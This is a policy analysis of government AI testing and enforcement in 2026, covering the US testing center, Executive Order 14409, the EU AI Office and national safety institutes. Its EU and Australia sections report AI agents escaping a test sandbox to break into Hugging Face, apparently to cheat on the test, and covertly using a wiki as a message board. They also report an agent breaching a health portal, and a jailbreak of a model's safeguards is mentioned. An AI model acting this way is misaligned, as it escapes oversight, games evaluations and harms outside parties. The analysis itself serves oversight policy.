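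The evidence on American models is less favorable to the center. When developers release a model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes its abilities, risks and testing. Transformer compared two cards, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and one for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Two cards are a small sample, and the center may have reported flaws privately or the developers may have left its findings out. Still, the British testers were working on the same models at about the same time, so this is one of the few fair comparisons available.

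Money probably explains part of the difference. Congress gives the center $10 million a year, and the center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer therefore puts the center's 2026 funds at about $15 million. By this count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and, with about 200 people, more than three times as many staff, which would leave the American center with fewer than 70.

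Congress could help the center, but only slowly. The bill that would establish the center in law would also raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House spending rule allowed. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but the rule kept them from introducing their amendments.

### A director for four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director since then.

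In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order. Budd wrote to the White House that month, asking it to let the center publish where possible. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

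In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Around April, the month Burns joined and left the center, the commerce secretary had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it.

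By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. A written rule could at least establish who may change a test report and whether they must record the change. Without one, nobody outside can tell whether a finding reached the president as the testers wrote it.

The order not to publish does not immediately reduce the staff's skills, but it may make the jobs less attractive to researchers who want others to read their work. Losing two directors in four months is more directly harmful, because new tests take time to build, and staff need a leader who can protect that time from more urgent requests. The center has also lost other staff, but there is no public count of how many designed tests.

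### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, a review works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
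2. They choose a threshold, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

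Under the order, the 30 days end when a model is released to partners, though they are often described as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. Officials would then have the model 30 days before the banks and two months before the public.

The order does not name the center. The three agencies must consult NIST's director, but only as one of several officials. The NSA's director makes the final determination, also after consulting others. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether this determination means choosing the threshold, deciding which models exceed it, or both.

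The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA would have the expertise and position to catch its errors. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape review, and the records would still show that every covered model had gone through the process correctly. The federation proposes independent assessors to reduce this risk.

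The NSA's own interests make an outside check more valuable. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore judging the hacking skills of models it may also want to use. It may still judge them well, and its knowledge of hacking is an excellent reason to involve it. But an agency can want a model to be powerful and also want the public to be safe from it, and these aims could conflict when it judges the model.

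The order also covers much less than the center's original scope. The tests concern cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon, or deceiving its operators, would not make a model a covered model. The order provided no new money and gave the agencies 60 days to design everything. The NSA could probably adapt tests it already had, but an agency starting from nothing would face premature load bearing, meaning it would have to do demanding work before it had built the capability.

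### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

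Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the directive. The reported trigger was a warning that Friday from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

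The center seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Another Transformer article, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

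Anthropic thought the order might stem from a misunderstanding about some flaws in Fable 5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials later worked with the company to make the models more secure and let it release them again. Officials also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

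The government may have been right about Fable 5. If the safeguards really were easy to get around, pulling the model quickly could have prevented serious harm, and the later repairs suggest there was a flaw to fix. But outsiders can't judge whether officials would treat the same flaw in another company's model the same way, because nobody published the standard that Fable 5 failed.

### A voluntary framework that stayed private

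The administration met the order's August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework, then declined to publish it. The order classified the tests but not the framework. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't released the text by 10 September. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that even much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

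Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Two reported details would limit what the reviewers can find. The framework excludes open models, even though the center examined such models in its DeepSeek reports and their hacking skills lag only months behind those of closed models. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release instead of early versions. A nearly finished model is the right one for testing safeguards, but those safeguards may hide what the model can do without them, and the company has little time left to fix serious problems.

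The framework and the export controls look like opposites, one voluntary and the other compulsory, but they have the same gap:

| | Voluntary framework | June export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, on paper | No |
| When it applies | Before release | After release, in this case |
| Models | Closed models that officials consider advanced and risky | Two named Anthropic models |
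| Published criteria | None | None |

After June, developers have a strong reason to volunteer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Both have a point. The government has shown that it has more authority over frontier models than the British institute does, but companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and Congress can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

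### Lost, or moved out of sight?

The events of 2026 may show that the United States has lost capability. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise. The center has lost two directors and other staff, and the two system cards don't include its findings. It also stopped publishing reports, but that isn't evidence of lost capability, because it was ordered to stop.

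The capability may instead have moved to agencies that work in secret. The NSA has far more experience of hacking than NIST, and it can use knowledge about attacks that can't be published. Officials may now be finding flaws that the center would have missed. But the evidence for this is an order assigning the work, which shows who has the authority to do it and very little about how well they do it.

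Neither reading fits all the evidence. Decisions have moved to the White House and cyber testing has moved toward the NSA, while much of the general expertise appears to remain at a center with an acting director. The country may be better protected against AI hacking than it was, but outsiders can't know. The "moved" reading is much weaker for biological weapons and loss of control, because the order didn't assign those tests to anyone else. If the center's staff leave, that capability could disappear.

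Some people told the Associated Press that the closer tie to the president could help the center by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money. The June withdrawal partly supports this view, since the center had tested the model and the people making the decision paid little attention. Staff who worked beside those people might have been harder to ignore. The British institute has a similar connection, since Jade Leung, one of its leaders, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its testers have still found flaws in new American models.

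The British institute still publishes, though, so outsiders can compare some of its findings with what ministers say. Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but such interference would probably not leave any. The center may not get more money quickly, since Congress sets most of its budget.

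### What outsiders can still check

Without public reports, outsiders can't judge the center's current work by most of the seven tests for telling real oversight from compliance theater. They can still look for its findings in other people's documents, such as the system cards that developers keep publishing. If developers repeatedly credit British testers with finding flaws and never mention the American center, private reporting will become a less convincing explanation for the lack of public reports.

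The older DeepSeek reports are still useful too. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun those tests, and a failure to reproduce the results would be informative. Researchers could also test DeepSeek's models for dangers the center overlooked, to get a rough idea of what its methods miss.

Outsiders can track staff departures even when test results are secret, because the new jobs of specialists who leave usually become known. Moves to the NSA or another government testing team would suggest that the capability has moved within government, while moves to AI companies would suggest that the government has lost it.

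Auditors with security clearances could use planted faults to test the classified review too. Congress could also ask, in a closed session, for every case since June in which a test changed a release decision, with the dates of both. For Fable 5, those dates would show whether the center's results reached the White House before Jassy's warning did.

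## Can the EU AI Office use the powers it has been given?

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order changes and impose fines. By early December, it had sent developers many questions, which is the mildest of its powers, but had not announced a compulsory test, an order or a fine.

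Four months is a short time for a new enforcer, but the work was urgent from the start because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had just broken into other organizations' computers during testing. The office's AI safety unit has about 40 people.

### What the four articles allow

The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these developers, says the office's approach that year was "very cooperative".

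The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It now has powers under four articles:

| Article | What the office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to many developers in August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
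| 101 | Impose fines | None |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers to ask, test and order as steps meant to follow one another. Suppose a developer tells the office that its new model can't break into a power company's network. If the office has doubts, it can ask for the test records. If the developer ignores the request, the office can send another and then impose a fine. If the records arrive but don't settle the matter, the office can test the model itself or have someone else do it.

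If the model turns out to be dangerous, the office would usually talk to the developer before giving an order. As Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the developer can offer commitments in these talks, and the Commission can make them binding. Only an order under Article 93 would force the model off the EU market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The law firm WSGR notes that models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

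The office can also fine a developer for giving a false or incomplete answer, or for refusing access to a model. This is an advantage over the British institute, which cannot penalize concealment. But the office's staff must first notice that an answer is false.

### Who decides what counts as safe

The Act's duties are broad, and a code of practice fills in much of the detail. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

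Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused big technology companies of weakening the code while the EU was drafting it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that American companies made up nearly half of the organizations invited to special workshops for model developers, while academics and civil society had less opportunity to take part. The unequal access is a better reason for concern than the share of American companies, since many leading developers are American.

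In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office has to enforce definitions that developers partly set. A developer decides what "safe" means for its model and when it has tested enough, and it doesn't have to disclose that these were decisions. The office could then end up deferring to developers' own policies, as American judges deferred to employers' policies.

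### Counting the staff

Reports in 2026 gave three different figures for the enforcement staff. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Three days later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. At the end of September, The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

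The figures of 36 and 40 probably describe the same unit, which most likely grew by about four people in two months. If the 38 had joined it as new recruits, it would have had 74 people, far more than the September count. The Associated Press may have mistaken the existing team for an expansion, or the recruits may have gone to other units or not yet arrived.

Each of these figures covers only part of the AI Office, which also works on matters such as innovation. They also count lawyers and policy officials together with people who can test a model, so the number of testers is probably well below 40.

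The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and tested just over 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year. If all 40 people in the EU unit tested models at the same rate per person, they would test about six a year. This estimate is crude because the British team was smaller at first and also did other research. But the EU unit has other work too, including reading developers' documents and following up on incidents.

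Recruiting will be harder for the EU than for the UK. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states and pay them on common salary scales, while the British institute has exceptions on nationality and pay.

The office can get some outside help. It announced a tender in 2025 and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A Scientific Panel of independent experts also advises it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

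ENISA's tests are the best evidence that the EU can examine a frontier model at all. They required no AI Office staff, but they are little evidence of what the office's own staff can do. Using contractors has a similar limit, because someone in the office still has to know which test to order and whether the result answers the question.

### The first requests

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the office sent developers letters titled "Simple request for information". It also asked developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", how they meet their additional duties.

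Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the safety questions asked:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
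- how they monitor a model's use after its release

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen linked that number to copyright, though some news reports give it as the number of companies asked about safety. She said the office had written to companies that hadn't published a required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions, so much of the first round was spent pursuing missing summaries and replies.

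The safety questions were more ambitious because they covered how much access evaluators actually get, not just whether a developer has an access policy.

Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. Virkkunen said the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of the others for months. These informal talks may have saved everyone time, but a misleading answer given in them probably doesn't carry a fine.

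In October, Virkkunen revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. The requests concerned the two companies' incidents that summer, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had already judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. This is a modest but good sign, since it means someone read them and wanted more.

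Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that the information requests are not findings, and Euronews reported no conclusion that either company had broken the law. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still reported questions to the two companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test.

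The AI Office did not discover the break-in itself. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI also reported the incident to the office. Both accounts can be true if the report came after the blog post.

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, but this became known only when independent researchers published their findings on 11 September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit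 security flaws.

The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI filed a report on a third case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, but Euractiv writes that the company did not.

A regulator that relies on such reports may know the least about developers that file the fewest. In October, the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may be going unreported. The office now has a complaint form and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which should help. But a lack of complaints would be poor evidence of compliance, as it was in New York.

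### Does the law cover a model that escapes?

The AI Act mainly regulates products. Many of its rules depend on whether a company has placed a product on the market or put it into service, and it has an exemption for research, testing and development. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put a model into service when the model escapes. A Commission official answered that the office would not enforce the Act during testing but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

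The Commission has also made a broader claim, telling Tech Policy Press that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The two positions are compatible if the duties apply during testing but the office steps in only after an escape. In that case, the office would not enforce the duty to prevent accidents until one had happened. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

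The official's reading leaves a gap. If a model escaped from a test in California and attacked a hospital in Brazil that has no European customers, the office would have trouble showing any effect on the EU market, even though the same weakness in the developer's precautions might let the next model into a hospital in Belgium. Herbosch similarly says that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

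The remedies also fit poorly, since nobody can recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut down the model and was using another. He would rather have the office check whether developers are keeping their promises in the code of practice. The office could also clarify what precautions it might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem. To do that, it would need people who can judge whether a test environment is secure.

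### National authorities are further behind

The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for uses the Act calls high-risk. These include sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting in surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Each of the 27 member states was supposed to name a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission they had done so. Naming a contact point is about the easiest step in setting up oversight, and everyone in Brussels can see whether a government has done it. A government that wanted only to look capable would probably have met the deadline. The delay therefore looks more like low priority, political disagreement or a lack of staff than isomorphic mimicry. Some of the other 19 may have had capable regulators but not completed the formalities.

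The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone AI systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on its guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

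The delay will help only if governments use it to hire and train people. The New York Times attributes the slow implementation of the Act partly to fears about competitiveness. If those fears are also the main reason for the delay, the national authorities could be as unprepared in December 2027 as they are now.

### Is the office carrying too much too soon?

The Commission maintains that the system is ready. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "a set of rules on paper". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Another spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

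Critics disagree with this for different reasons. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Benifei believes the office has enough legal power but needs political backing, money and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

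This is arguably an ordinary early stage. The office had a year of informal contact with developers before it could punish them, and it began with its least demanding power, asking questions. It would be more worrying if the office had ordered a recall in its first month without testing the model. Mätzler, who has no obvious reason to flatter the office, says it had "done its homework" before sending the questions.

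The argument that the office faces premature load bearing rests on its workload. The 40 people in the safety unit face more developers, more capable models and more incidents than the EU expected when it wrote the Act. The office as a whole also enforces the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. On 2 December the EU added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If the staff can't keep up, the easiest way to close a case will be to accept a developer's commitments without checking them. The records would contain a structured dialogue and a binding promise, which outsiders might mistake for successful enforcement.

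So far the evidence fits an early stage slightly better than a capability trap. The office asked sensible questions and was not satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. But it has shown only that it can ask questions, and the staffing figures give little reason to expect it to run many evaluations of its own soon. If its duties keep growing faster than the unit does, it could still fall into the trap.

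The office could make better use of Article 91 without waiting for more staff. It has asked developers how much access they give to outside evaluators, and it could ask the evaluators the same question. If a developer claimed to have given evaluators a model without safeguards and they had never received one, the office could prove that the answer was false without running any tests. It could then fine the developer under Article 101.

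## Have the newer AI safety institutes copied the name or the function?

Most governments with an AI safety institute adopted the idea within about three years of the Bletchley Park summit, so their institutes are the most direct test of whether isomorphic mimicry is occurring in AI oversight. The evidence is mixed. Singapore and Japan have led tests that other countries joined, but Australia announced its institute before saying what it would cost, and then planned to give it much harder work within six months of opening.

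### New bodies and renamed ones

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published in 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, separated institutes that governments had built from scratch, such as Japan's, from those based on existing organizations, such as Singapore's. The table combines the think tank's figures with later ones from two Australian comparisons, Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* and Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). The last column refers to two international tests in 2025.

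| Country | Origin | Funding | Joint tests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | US$37 million to set up in 2022; about A$11 million a year in 2026 | Co-led both |
| Japan | New body under a government IT agency, February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Co-led both |
| France | Two national laboratories, July 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Took part |
| South Korea | Agreed to join the network, May 2024 | No detailed plans by autumn 2024 | Took part |
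| Canada | Part of the industry department | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Took part |
| Australia | Part of the industry department, June 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | Took part before it had an institute |

Of the bodies in the 2024 comparison, only the EU AI Office had regulatory powers. Australia's AI Safety Institute has none. It describes "in-house technical specialists" on its website but doesn't say how many there are.

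India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (2026) did not list it among the network's ten members.

### Why governments wanted one

Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures all seem to have contributed in Australia, where the records are best. In a briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials told ministers that announcing the institute on 25 November 2025 would reaffirm Australia's commitments from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The promise to other governments was clearly one reason for the institute, but officials withheld parts of the briefing, so other reasons may have mattered more.

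Imitation is visible in how the industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute. In a 2025 interview, he was asked what it would cost, how many people would work there and where it would be, and he answered only the last question. Dudley-Nicholson reports that when a senator later objected that its budget was far smaller than those of its peers, Ayres replied partly that it was "set up much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department. Pritchett and colleagues would recognize this as an appeal to resemblance instead of results, though the institute had barely opened and had few results to cite.

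Professional networks had an influence through hiring. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Such recruits bring a settled idea of what an institute should do, but also skills that are hard to get any other way.

Elsewhere we have to infer the motives from dates. South Korea hosted the summit where governments agreed to form the network, and signed up before announcing detailed plans of its own, which suggests that diplomacy came first. Japan named its institute's first head three months after Bletchley, so both diplomacy and the British example probably played a part. Canada set aside money in its 2024 budget, but that doesn't show which pressure mattered most.

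Singapore and France fit the theory less well. Singapore's center was more than a year old when Britain announced its institute, so it can't have been a copy. France gave the work to its national institutes for computer science and for measurement. Both governments may have adopted a label to join the network, but they gave it to organizations with relevant skills. By autumn 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations, Singapore had already tested a frontier model by attacking it.

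Diplomatic pressure also had limits. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but were not on the 2026 list of members, although the EU was. Kenya was on the list even though it had not been part of the agreement.

### What the joint tests did

The network began work in November 2024 and ran its first joint test that month. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, a study led by Singapore, Japan and the UK of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Kiswahili, and a tester who doesn't speak Kiswahili could mistake the response for a refusal if it opens politely before giving the forbidden instructions.

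The same three countries led the third test, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). This is modest evidence that the office had people who could run such a test a year before it could demand access to a model.

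The network's main purpose was to improve testing methods, as the titles of the two reports listed in Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* show. The exercises were not designed to decide which models were safe to release. Better methods are still valuable. If two institutes test whether the same agent can break into a practice network, but one stops it after 20 steps and the other allows 200, the agent may fail the first test and pass the second. Unless the institutes compare settings, their ministers will get contradictory advice.

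In December 2025 the American center hosted the network's members in San Diego to look for common ground on automated evaluations, and the network later published a document on best practice. NIST (2026) said that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's efforts, and that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Smaller members therefore get methods that larger ones have already worked on, but they may also inherit the larger institutes' priorities and blind spots.

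By then the network had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK had become its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name omits "safety", but the members kept working on much the same problem.

Australia gained practice and contacts from these tests before it had an institute, by sending researchers from bodies such as CSIRO, the national science agency. This is the reverse of mimicry, since Australia was doing a little of the work before it had the organization meant to do it. It also makes it less clear what the institute would add. The best answer is probably a permanent team that can explain the researchers' results to ministers and regulators and ask for the next test.

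### Australia's first six months

Australia's AI Safety Institute opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal and took information. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information has since become public.

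The government did not learn of the breach until September, when OpenAI emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). In the meantime, Charlton told the forum in July that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". He said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

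The model was a prototype still in training, and a new institute testing other versions could hardly have foreseen what it would do. OpenAI was responsible for the delay. But the message to a general inbox suggests that the institute and OpenAI had not yet set up an emergency contact, or that OpenAI chose not to use it.

The institute has agreements with some developers. Anthropic has promised to share findings on its models' capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations, much as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

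The institute's first publication, released in August, was a study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organizations interact, and who could control each risk. The department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an independent research organization, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The subject was timely, and commissioning the right study takes some judgment. But the study described risks, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether the safety institute's own staff can test a model.

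In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). OpenAI told the committee it would support compulsory incident reporting.

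The government went further in November, announcing a separate regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checking, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The plan goes beyond the British model and addresses a problem Australia had experienced, so it is some evidence against mimicry, or at least evidence that a government can start by copying and then adapt.

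The danger now is premature load bearing, in which an institute is given more work than it can yet do. About A$3.5 million of the institute's A$29.9 million was for the financial year that ended in June 2026, which leaves roughly A$8.8 million a year after that. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads (an invented but plausible figure), that would pay for 35 people and leave nothing for computing power or anything else. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and about 14 times the money.

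Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the November plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in the online journal Pearls and Irritations, had already proposed spending up to A$100 million a year. Money would help most if it brought in specialists before the legal duty to assess models took effect.

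### A label or a division of labor?

A small institute can easily be a new name for people who already worked in a ministry. Canada's agreement with Australia contains a hint of this. An official signed it on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, who was both executive director of the Canadian institute and the industry department's senior official for strategic policy (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026)). Someone with two demanding jobs may have little time for either. But the head of an institute doesn't need to design tests, and a senior official may get its findings to a minister faster than a full-time scientist.

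Reliance on a larger partner can also become an excuse. Under its agreement with Britain, signed in May 2026, Australia is to share information and expertise, learn good ways of testing and do joint research. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention access to unreleased models. The agreement with Canada is not legally binding, provides no money and does not authorize sharing classified material.

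That last limit matters because a government is most likely to classify the most serious findings, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. The AI agreements alone wouldn't guarantee that Australia receives these findings, but it might still get them through its signals intelligence agency, which works with the institute and has long exchanged secrets with Britain.

A partner can also lose access to models. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from the British institute for 17 days, any country relying on British tests of those models would have had to wait too. In such a case, Australia's access would depend on the developer consenting, the US government not objecting and Britain being willing to share.

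The case for specialization is still strong. Ten governments would waste effort by building the same biology tests, and most of them could not hire enough people to do it well. Medicines regulators also rely on one another's work. A Japanese or Kenyan tester can find failures in local languages that a larger British team would miss, and regulators need to know how a model behaves in their own country's hospitals and schools.

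Specializing could improve a small institute's access to models. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an institute could earn access by being unusually good at one thing. Australia has several possible specialties. It is working with CSIRO on how people can oversee very capable systems, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that the country could provide verification for international agreements on AI.

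But its plans are broader than that. Weatherall reports that Kate Conroy, the institute's head, told the July forum it would address both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to the most vulnerable people. An institute of this size could do a few of these things well, but it would have to say which ones it was leaving to others.

### When reliance is a capability

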